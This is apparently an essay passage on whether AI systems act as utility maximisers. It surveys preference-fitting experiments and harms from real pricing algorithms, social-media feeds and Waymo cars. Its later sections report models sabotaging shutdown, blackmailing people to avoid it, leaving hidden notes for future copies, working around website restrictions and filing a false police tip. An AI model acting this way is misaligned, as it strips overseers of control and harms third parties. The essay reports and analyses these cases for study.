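Behaving acceptably "almost always" is a weaker standard for software than for people, because software can make far more decisions. An agent that behaves acceptably in 99.99 per cent of situations would have about a 90 per cent chance of passing a test of 1,000 situations without a failure. It would still behave unacceptably about 100 times in a million decisions, and Minai expects there to be millions or billions of such agents. Whether this is tolerable depends on how bad the failures are, which he thinks nobody can know in advance.

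AI also probably doesn't have to share animals' drives. Minai includes self-preservation among the basic drives of any generally intelligent agent, and derives risk avoidance and the pursuit of dominance from it. Animals have these drives because those without them left fewer descendants. Developers can select AI for other things, and Drexler warns against carrying biological assumptions over to machines. Still, a nursing robot that didn't try to avoid falling down the stairs would be of little use, so its work may require some concern for its own safety.

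Minai believes that even modest versions of the qualities on his second list could let an agent "bootstrap itself to ever higher capability levels", but he doesn't estimate how long this would take.

### The pace of institutions

How quickly AI changes the world may depend less on what kind of mind it has than on how fast people and organisations change. Grace imagines a brief golden age of science in which progress is extremely fast only in fields where thinking was the main bottleneck, and so not in medicine. She also points out that what people can achieve depends on their rights, relationships and role in society, and that people may decide not to give AI the same opportunities.

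The kind of task matters too, because an explicit objective works best where people can check the answers. AI may therefore look most like a maximiser in mathematics and programming, and least like one in politics or management. An emphasis on institutions shifts attention in the misalignment debate from the machine to its surroundings, such as the property it can hold and the decisions people let it make. In the takeoff debate, it separates the speed of AI research from the speed of its effects. Even if research sped up sharply, hospitals, courts and factories might take years to change. That delay wouldn't help much against an AI that could do serious damage without anyone adopting it.

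### Less danger or less predictability

If advanced AI is broad and has no single fixed goal, the paperclip argument loses one of its main assumptions. The assurance that narrow maximisers stay in small worlds no longer applies either, because nobody can list in advance what a nursing robot or an open-ended intelligence will encounter. Only Drexler's AI services remain partly confined, as long as people keep setting limits on each task.

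As with the route planner, the worst that a system can do depends on the actions available to it, whether or not its preferences are coherent. But a system with less coherent preferences is less dangerous in two respects. First, a maximiser with a faulty goal will look for the harmful action, take it whenever doing so serves that goal, and have a reason to prevent anyone from correcting the fault, whereas a weak pseudo-agent will take it only if its rules happen to lead there. Second, seizing power would probably require a long plan, which an agent whose goals change every week would find hard to carry out.

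An agent can be incoherent and still persistent enough to do great harm. People often violate the axioms of expected-utility theory, and some have seized governments. Neither Carlsmith's three properties nor the theorem about retargetable decision-makers requires maximisation. An exploitable AI's money and abilities may also end up serving whoever exploits it.

If advanced AI is not a utility maximiser, people also lose some of their means of controlling it. Engineers can read the utility model of ACAS X and correct it. They can build a quantiliser only if they can rank its actions. If an AI's motives are spread across millions of weak constraints, or change as it develops, engineers have to rely much more on testing, and tests can cover only a small part of the situations a general system will encounter. Such an AI might be quite safe, but that would be difficult to establish before using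 it.

Whether AI is a maximiser matters much less for takeoff. Drexler's research services would speed one another up whether or not they maximised utility functions, and Grace's reasons for doubting a sudden explosion would apply equally to a perfect maximiser.

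## Experiments on whether trained models behave as maximisers

Researchers usually test whether a language model maximises anything by first asking it to choose between pairs of outcomes. The choices often look like a maximiser's, but they are a poor guide to how the model behaves on tasks. Newer systems have replaced most of the models tested, and the results from 2025 in particular are out of date.

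### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Most of this work began with *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes by answering "A" or "B". The outcomes came from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid hitting the earth. They generally asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders to estimate the probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other. The list has 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about a sample, concentrating on pairs whose outcomes the model seemed to value about equally.

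They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices. Since the answers varied, they treated the utility of each outcome as a random number from a normal distribution, with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x has a mean of 1.0, y has a mean of 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 73 per cent of the time. A computer finds the means and variances that best fit some of the choices, and the researchers check whether they predict the rest. If a model's preferences run in circles, no set of means can predict them well.

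The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes showed circular preferences, the kind that a money pump exploits. A model that answered at random would show them in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular.

A model can rank outcomes consistently if its preferences contain no cycles, but an expected-utility maximiser must also value each gamble at its expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models departed less from this rule, including when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility of individual candidates winning, weighted by each candidate's chance of winning. Of their results, this finding most directly supports the view that trained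 models behave as maximisers.

The experiments also included questions with no list of options, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The fitted function therefore predicts some answers beyond the original questionnaire, but it leaves many unexplained, and what a model says it would do is weak evidence of how it would act.

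When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over both orders turns this tendency into a 50 per cent preference for each outcome. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference this way when they have to choose, and averaging did make the utility functions fit much better. Their interpretation is reasonable, but an agent at work usually sees its options in only one order, so its choices may be less consistent than the averaged ones.

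### Preferences that shift

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes to the questions altered the results. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software logs. The utilities hardly changed, but most of the checks covered only GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. According to *An Economy of AI Agents*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell soon challenged the idea that language models have stable preferences. Other researchers have since found unstable preferences by changing the set of options, the situation or the strength of an outcome.

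A utility function can fit a language model's choices almost automatically. The model gives each possible next token (a word or word-fragment) a score, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(score). *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that if the model states its choice in a single token, this is the same formula economists use for a person who maximises utility with some random error. We can therefore call the scores utilities for any one menu of options, but whether the model has stable preferences depends on whether the scores carry over to other menus. In the paper's experiments on investment choices, models responded coherently to the economic content of the options, though irrelevant features such as an option's position also affected their choices.

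In the same study, researchers trained an open model to have a particular utility function, with two levels of risk aversion. Their method accurately recovered both levels from the model's choices on menus that were not used in its training. So a developer can deliberately train a model to have a consistent utility function, at least for a narrow set of financial choices, even if ordinary training doesn't produce one.

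The way a situation is described can also strongly affect what models choose. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) offered models a choice that included a premium product and varied the description of the purchase. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the description suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. Calling the purchase a special treat had the largest effect. This may still be consistent behaviour, since someone buying a treat may sensibly want something better. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account made the premium choice 36 per cent more common, which is harder to justify if the money is worth the same.

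In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) devised a more demanding test. If a model prefers a drug that relieves the symptoms of a disease to a new public library, it should also prefer a drug that cures the disease to the same library. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had the model choose between each version and 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair, and counted how often it chose the version. If the model's preferences are coherent, this number should never fall as the versions get better.

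Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5 per cent of the sequences passed. The models picked the better of two versions about 97 per cent of the time when comparing them directly, but didn't apply that ranking consistently when comparing the versions with something else. Passing rates were lowest for outcomes about religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements in their training texts.

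A failure rate of 40 per cent is less serious than it sounds, because a sequence fails if the number falls at any one of its six steps. A model with an 8 per cent chance of a small dip at each step would fail about 39 per cent of the time. Most sequences did rise overall. The test can also be too lenient, because a sequence that stays level passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on had the highest passing rate, 80.1 per cent, but also the smallest share of sequences with a statistically reliable upward trend. It may have passed partly because its numbers depended little on how good the version was.

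### Several rankings in one model

A model with inconsistent preferences could have one ranking that it applies unreliably, or it could have several rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) to compare 50 jokes, 50 cities by population, 50 radioactive isotopes by half-life, and 50 people whom a runaway car might kill.

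A model might have one ranking with the same amount of noise around every item. If it then picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when Chawla and colleagues kept the wording and the order of the options fixed. One model, gpt-oss-20b, chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete.

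This doesn't completely rule out the kind of utility function that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because it allows more noise for some outcomes than for others. Suppose A has a mean utility of 2 and a standard deviation of 10, while B and C have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1. The model will pick B over C almost every time but A over C only 58 per cent of the time, which breaks the rule even though there is a single ranking. However, such a function can produce a full circle, like the one with the athlete, the executive and the old woman, only by a fluke of sampling.

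Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several consistent rankings predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking. They compare a language model to a parliament, whose votes can be circular even when each member's ranking is consistent. The estimated number of rankings varied widely by model and topic. Google's Gemma 4 31B seemed to have one ranking for whom to sacrifice but about three for which jokes were funnier. DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to have almost five for whom to sacrifice, although the method becomes less reliable at around five.

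Some of these rankings probably reflect confused knowledge rather than separate sets of values, since OLMo 3 7B also seemed to have almost five rankings of American cities by population, which is a matter of fact. If a model does contain several sets of values, the danger depends on how long the model acts on each one. A model that drew a new set at every step would struggle to carry out a long plan, while one that kept the same set for a whole task could act like a maximiser until the task was over. We can't find out which happens by asking the model separate questions.

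### Whether larger models are more consistent

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models are more consistent, which would mean that AI behaves more like a maximiser as it improves. Later evidence is mixed.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, asked 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, to choose which of two questions to answer, and then to answer it. More capable models had fewer circular preferences (correlation −0.67). The correlation weakened to −0.60 after the researchers excluded six models that strongly tended to pick the option in a particular position. The rank correlation fell to −0.43, which could be due to chance. For choices between professional tasks, such as work in real estate or health care, the correlation was only −0.25 after a similar exclusion.

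Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all 20 models, because circular preferences are incoherent whatever causes them. That is fair for judging how easy a model is to exploit. But if larger models have merely stopped favouring the first option, we learn little about whether their goals have become more consistent.

Ajayi and colleagues found no clear benefit from model size. Without reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed 25 per cent of their sequences, the middle one 54 per cent and the largest 41 per cent. Reasoning before answering raised all three rates, to 58, 74 and 59 per cent. But with reasoning, the pass rate of GLM-4.5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, fell from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. Companies often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes any effect of size hard to isolate.

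The studies also measure different things. A model can avoid circular preferences among 500 fixed outcomes and still respond inconsistently when one of those outcomes gets slightly better. The trend that Mazeika and colleagues found was probably real for 2024 models, but it is weak evidence that a much more capable model would have a single stable utility function.

### What models choose and how they work

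Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models try harder at a task when success leads to an outcome they say they prefer. Someone who says they care deeply about a charity, for example, should try harder in a competition if the prize goes to that charity. Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the choice experiments with seven models. Utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted 94 per cent of the rest, so the models' stated preferences were very coherent.

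They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. The instructions said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome. One version named an outcome the model ranked highly, such as saving the lives of people from a country it favoured, and the other named one it ranked low. Three AI judges compared the results without knowing which version had produced which work.

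| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from the 50 per cent expected by chance. Telling the models to try hard improved their work, so they weren't already doing their best. They also took account of what the sponsor was paying for, because their work got worse when the cause was harmful. Letting the models reason first made no difference on the essay task, and neither did a larger gap between the two outcomes' utilities.

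These results count against the claim that the fitted utilities are goals the models pursue in their work. A maximiser would write a better essay if doing so made an outcome it ranked highly more likely. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, although the effect of harmful causes suggests that they took some notice. The experiment also can't rule out that they had a different goal, such as following the instructions in front of them, which would explain why an instruction to try hard worked so well. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that an alarming preference in a questionnaire is not necessarily a safety concern, but they did not test the most advanced models and they recommend continued monitoring.

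Models' stated preferences also differ from those they show in games with other players. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to standard questionnaires on social preferences with their choices in strategic games. Every model placed a high value on environmental outcomes in the questionnaires. In the games, the models valued these outcomes substantially less and also gave less weight to their partner's payoff. Concern about inequality was close to zero in both. A developer who relied on the questionnaires would therefore overestimate how well these models balance their own score against other considerations.

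This result gives some reason to worry about single-minded maximisation, but it falls well short of showing it. The models gave these considerations less weight in the games, which is different from ignoring them. Players in a competitive game may also assume they are supposed to win.

A model also needs some skill to be an effective maximiser, and early language models had little. *An Economy of AI Agents* reports that GPT-4 Turbo, the best model on one test of strategic economic reasoning in 2024, scored only 33 per cent better than guessing. In another set of tests, almost all models did barely better than guessing when they had to maximise a company's profit. These results are also out of date, but they show that consistent preferences and the ability to act on them can develop separately.

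Wang and colleagues had models choose between tasks and start the one they chose, which makes the experiments closer to ordinary work than a questionnaire is. In one experiment, a model could alphabetise a list of words or a list twice as long. In another, it could write some metaphors or twice as many. Models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference was larger in more capable models. The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome.

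Nobody seems to have trained the models to dislike tedious work, and companies would presumably prefer models that don't. An agent that cut corners on dull tasks because of this dislike would be misaligned in a small way. But a mild preference for shorter lists fits Grace's account of pseudo-agents at least as well as it fits the maximiser account.

### Consistent mistakes and erratic ones

Another approach is to look at how models fail. A maximiser with the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction again and again, while a system with no stable goal should go wrong in many directions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these two kinds of failure with a standard formula from statistics:

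error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one, and variance is how widely the results scatter around their own average. Suppose three assistants each have to book a meeting for noon:

| Assistant | Times booked | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Always 3 pm | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| Second | 9 am or 3 pm, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
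| Third | 2 pm or 4 pm, equally often | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10% |

The first two make equally large errors, but only the first acts as though it had a different goal. Hägele and colleagues call the last column error-incoherence. They measured it on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and programming tasks, usually asking for at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on probabilities. For programming, they looked at which tests each attempt passed. Failing the same test on every attempt contributes bias, and failing different tests on different attempts contributes variance.

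Hägele and colleagues tested models including the Qwen3 family, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, the last three now superseded. In every setting, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder questions take longer. To allow for that, the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were noticeably more erratic.

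Size had a less consistent effect. Among the Qwen3 models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, variance also accounted for a smaller share of their errors. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with size, although the trend was noisy.

Variance can make up a rising share of a model's error even as its behaviour becomes less erratic in absolute terms. If a small model has a bias² of 60 and a variance of 40, variance accounts for 40 per cent of its error. If a larger model has a bias² of 10 and a variance of 20, that share rises to 67 per cent, even though the variance has halved. The larger model has less error of both kinds, but consistent error has fallen proportionally more than erratic error.

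Hägele and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained small networks to imitate an optimiser by predicting each step that a simple algorithm takes towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The experiment is useful because the goal was known exactly, though predicting these steps is far simpler than running a business.

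Averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias. If bias² is 4 and variance is 12, variance accounts for 75 per cent of the error. The average of four independent attempts has a variance of 3, so its share falls to 43 per cent. Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini that variance falls this way. An agent that acts in the world often can't use this method, because an action such as emailing a customer takes effect on the first attempt.

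They conclude that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their results do favour the view that failures are unstructured for the tasks they tested, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. All their main measurements used tasks with a known right answer, and they believe the training goals for these tasks were basically sound. People who fear maximisers worry about the case where developers train a model on the wrong goal. The researchers acknowledge that bias from that goal could then come to dominate as the model gets more capable, because the other sources of error would shrink.

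Bias and variance are also imperfect signs of whether a system has a goal. A student who wants to pass an exam may still guess differently each time at a question they can't answer, which would count as variance. A model that always fails the same programming test may lack the skill to pass it, which would count as bias. Separating the two can show how predictable a model's failures are, but researchers need other evidence to tell what the model was trying to do.

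### Signs of single-minded goals

The paperclip maximiser never decides that it has enough paperclips, and it gives no weight to anything else. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o had a different shape. For many goods, the value of a quantity N was close to

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

so that going from 10 units to 20 added as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

A maximiser with utilities like these would balance its goals, so maximising does not by itself make a system single-minded. Suppose it divides 100 units between two goods to maximise the sum of their utilities, and a is 1.1 for the first good and 1 for the second. It will choose about 52 units of the first and 48 of the second. If utility were instead proportional to quantity, with the same weights, it would choose 100 units of the first and none of the second.

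A model can balance several goals and still weight them very badly. GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States, and that its own well-being mattered more than that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model may deny such preferences when asked directly. But Zhou and Ackerman found that outcomes of this kind did not motivate the models they tested, so we can't assume that GPT-4o would have acted on these values.

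Mazeika and colleagues also looked for instrumental goals. They wrote 20 short scenarios in which one situation makes a good result more likely, such as working hard and getting a promotion. The larger the model, the more closely the value it placed on a situation matched the value of the results that situation would probably lead to. The pattern disappeared when the scenario was unrealistic, for instance when working hard made a promotion less likely. So the models treated some things as means to an end, as a maximiser would, but relied more on ordinary expectations about the world than on the probabilities given in the scenarios.

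Mazeika and colleagues' results on power fit the theorems less well. Models moderately preferred outcomes that would give an AI power without force, and this preference did not grow with scale. Larger models were more opposed to power gained by coercion, with some exceptions, whereas a maximiser that valued only outcomes would have no such objection. But larger models were also less willing to have their preferences reversed in future, especially their strong ones, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that the models actively resist being changed.

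Their findings about time are harder to reconcile with a stable long-term goal. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different amount after a delay of up to five years. In larger models, the value of delayed money increasingly followed a hyperbolic curve, as it tends to in people. If an agent values money delayed by t months at 1/(1 + t) of its full value, it will choose $100 now over $150 next month, because the $150 is worth only $75 to it. But it will choose $150 in 13 months over $100 in 12 months, because they are worth about $10.70 and $7.70 to it now. If it can reconsider after a year, it will switch to the $100. An agent like this has trouble keeping to a long plan, whereas one that discounts by the same percentage every month doesn't reverse its choices in this way.

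Even the hyperbolic curve may make the models look more orderly than they were. Mazeika and colleagues' main analysis left out the models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave the Qwen3 models a standard 27-question test of patience, then looked more closely at where their choices switched from the earlier reward to the later one, and found no stable underlying preference. In smaller models, step-by-step reasoning strengthened the bias towards immediate rewards.

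Some of the most worrying evidence comes from tests in which models could take actions. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes several from 2025. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down. A Claude model tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down, and when it expected to lose its memory, it tried to leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. These models have since been superseded, but their actions match what the theory of instrumental goals would predict and are better evidence of dangerous behaviour than any answer to a questionnaire.

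It is less clear that the models acted this way because they were maximising something. A model might block its own shutdown because it can't finish a task once it is off, or because it was trained on many stories in which machines do so. If it is protecting its task, it should stop resisting when shutdown no longer interferes with the task. If it is imitating stories, it should resist less when the situation doesn't resemble one. The distinction matters for fixing the problem, although a person being blackmailed would be harmed in either case.

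Models behaved very differently when nobody gave them a task. Wang and colleagues told 20 models that they had some free time and gave them a computer with internet access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models did more and explored more topics, while weaker ones often got confused by the tools and stopped early. None of these activities looks like the start of a plan to acquire resources. But each session lasted at most ten turns, so a model had little time to use anything it acquired. An agent with a budget and several weeks to reach a goal would have much more reason to acquire resources.

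## What optimising systems have done in use

Pricing programs, recommender systems and driverless cars have operated among the public for years, and their record provides a test of Naudé's claim that narrow AI raises safety issues but not alignment issues. The relevant questions are what each system optimised, what it left out, what limited the harm, and whether it sought power or resources. The narrow systems below did some serious harm, mostly because of what their objectives or models left out. None of them is known to have tried to get more power than its makers gave it.

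### Pricing programs that learned not to compete

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market in which two firms each used a very narrow AI, a program that only set the firm's price. The programs used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a table with an entry for every combination of a situation and an action. Each program could choose among 15 prices and stored only the two prices from the previous period, so its table covered 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations and had 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries.

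Each entry estimates the total profit, with later profits discounted, from charging a given price in a given situation. After every period the program updates the entry it has just used:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × best entry for the next situation)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the discount factor. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old entry is 4. If the program earns 0.3 and the best entry for the next situation is 5, the new entry is 0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 5), or about 4.16. The program mostly tries prices at random at first, but later it nearly always charges the price with the highest entry, so it closely approximates a maximiser in a very small world.

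Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they had no way to communicate. They still learned to charge much more than competing firms would. Calvano and colleagues measured the firms' gain as a share of the distance from competition to monopoly:

gain = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The average gain was between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented.

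To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one of them to lower its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival typically responded by dropping to about 1.54. In most cases both programs returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The cut reduced the first program's discounted profits by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. Each program had learned to punish a price cut and to expect the same from its rival.

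| Simulated market | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Two firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms that give the future little weight (δ = 0.35) | 16% |
| Two trained programs that have just met | About 20%, then rising |

The fourth row fits the theorems about power-seeking, in which the agent's behaviour also depends on how far ahead it looks. The last row is a reason for caution, because the programs had learned to cooperate with one rival and had to learn again when they met another, though relearning took less than a tenth as long.

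The programs also learned very slowly. They typically needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, which would take 97 years if prices changed once an hour. They began to raise prices much earlier, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that more advanced algorithms sometimes learn to collude much faster. But *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes an experiment in which collusion broke down when the programs moved from their training environment to the market. It also finds little evidence that many firms use Q-learning to set prices. The simulations show that a tiny maximiser can learn to collude, but market data are needed to establish whether this happens in real markets.

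### Margins at German petrol stations

German petrol stations have to report every price change to a public database, which makes Germany a good place to study pricing software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after this software became widely available to the stations in 2017, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarised the work in an article with the same title.

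Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in behaviour. They measured how often each station changed its price, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

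Adopting the software raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price, by roughly 15 per cent. In markets with only two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and then by almost 40 per cent relative to markets where none did. If the software had simply been better at predicting demand, a station should have gained whether or not its neighbours used it too.

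An earlier version of the study, by Assad and colleagues (2021), found that in markets with two stations, prices rose by about 4 cents a litre when both adopted the programs, or €2 on a 50-litre tank. There was no significant change at stations with no local competitor. Margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the programs, as we would expect if the programs needed time to learn.

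The study can't rule out some other explanations. Well-managed stations might be both more likely to buy the software and better at raising margins, so the researchers predicted whether each station had adopted it from the share of its brand's stations that had. This deals with differences between managers, but not with other changes a brand made to its pricing strategy at the same time. The researchers also couldn't see which software a station used. If two neighbours bought from the same supplier, the supplier's program might have coordinated their prices, which is different from two programs learning separately. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

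According to its developers, the software is designed to maximise profit. Profit doesn't account for what higher prices cost drivers, much as the route planner's earnings didn't account for the bystanders. Competition was the main limit on the harm, since one neighbour without the software was enough to keep margins down in a small market. The law limited the harm less because, as *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains, high prices are generally lawful if firms reach them without communicating.

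The simulated pricing programs learned to influence a rival by punishing it, which helped them earn more, although nobody had written this into their objective. So a system with 15 actions can acquire something like an instrumental goal, as long as those actions affect another agent. None of the programs, however, sought money to spend or control over anything except the price.

Naudé could call this a problem for competition law rather than AI alignment, since the software did what its owners wanted. But that doesn't make the harm minor, and better testing against the owners' aims wouldn't have prevented it.

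### Feeds that maximise engagement

Some of the harm from recommender systems falls on their users. Social media companies typically rank posts by how likely each user is to click on, share or like them. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm selected for users with the posts they would have seen in reverse-chronological order, and asked the users about both sets. The researchers registered their analysis in advance, so they couldn't choose the most striking comparison afterwards.

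The algorithm showed people more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards the other political side. People said these posts made them feel worse about that side. They also didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them.

Suppose 12 per cent of readers respond to an insulting post and 8 per cent to a thoughtful one. An algorithm that ranks posts by responses puts the insult first, even if most of the people responding wish they had never seen it. The result resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which a system increases what its goal includes at the expense of what the goal omits. However, the audit found a difference between two feeds, not a collapse in users' well-being.

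The researchers also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it might have reinforced echo chambers. People often prefer posts from their own side, so a feed built from their ratings may hide polite disagreement as well as abuse.

This case is harder for Naudé to classify as a safety issue. An algorithm that selects political posts its users don't prefer is misaligned with them, even if it benefits the company that sells advertising. This misalignment required no general intelligence or self-improvement.

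The damage was limited because the algorithm could only choose and reorder posts that people had already written, and users could close the app. It did compete for attention, which is valuable to the company, but attention was its assigned objective, not a means to another goal. The audit doesn't show whether there were slower effects, such as people writing angrier posts because angry posts get more readers. It also describes the ranking Twitter used when the study first appeared in 2023, so present feeds may differ.

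### Driverless cars in closed lanes

Waymo's driverless cars are specialised systems, though not necessarily utility maximisers in the textbook sense. They have to handle whatever happens on a public road, and in 2026 they repeatedly drove into places where they should have stopped.

The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo cars near Phoenix entered freeway construction zones once on April 11 and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a lane closure. Waymo paused its freeway rides, recalled its cars to update the software, and resumed freeway service later in the year.

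The update didn't solve the problem. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson told KQED, in a statement quoted in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that their freeway operations were "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and stopped its driverless freeway rides nationwide.

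Waymo then issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars, which could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

The federal road safety regulator's earlier recall report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two possible causes for the construction-zone problem. The cars may have failed to recognise the zone, which is a factual error, or they may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, which is an error about what matters more. The route planner could have made either error.

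Unforeseen situations don't explain every failure, because a system can detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. Another recall report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes how a car on a faster road could detect a flooded lane it might not be able to cross, then slow down without stopping.

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars have a good record on crashes. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis is Waymo's own, but the difference is large. A city that banned the cars because of the freeway incidents could easily end up with more injuries.

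The crash record and the freeway ban are compatible because a car that drives through a closure without hitting anyone doesn't appear in the crash figures, however close it came to a worker. An average also doesn't show whether failures happen together. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, other drivers may still read them correctly, but Waymo's cars share software and can all make the same mistake on the same day. To judge whether the cars are worse than people at construction zones, we would also need to know how often people drive into those zones.

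The harm was limited mostly because other people could restrict the cars. The regulator could bar them from freeways, and Waymo could change every car's software. According to the regulator's notice, Waymo restricted the weather in which the cars could drive and updated their maps while it worked on a permanent remedy for flooded roads. In Savage's terms, this made the cars' world smaller. Waymo had earlier made that world larger by adding freeways, so a system's world stays small only as long as somebody keeps it small.

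The later recall suggests that the cars were bad at following police who direct traffic by hand. This flaw explains incidents like the one in which a car tried to pass the police, without assuming that the car was resisting authority or trying to avoid control. None of the reports describes a car seeking resources or trying to prevent an update.

### Claude and restrictions on real websites

General systems can respond to a restriction in ways that narrow ones can't. In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes actions its Claude models took on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most of the cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

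In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, so it probably did little damage. But Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

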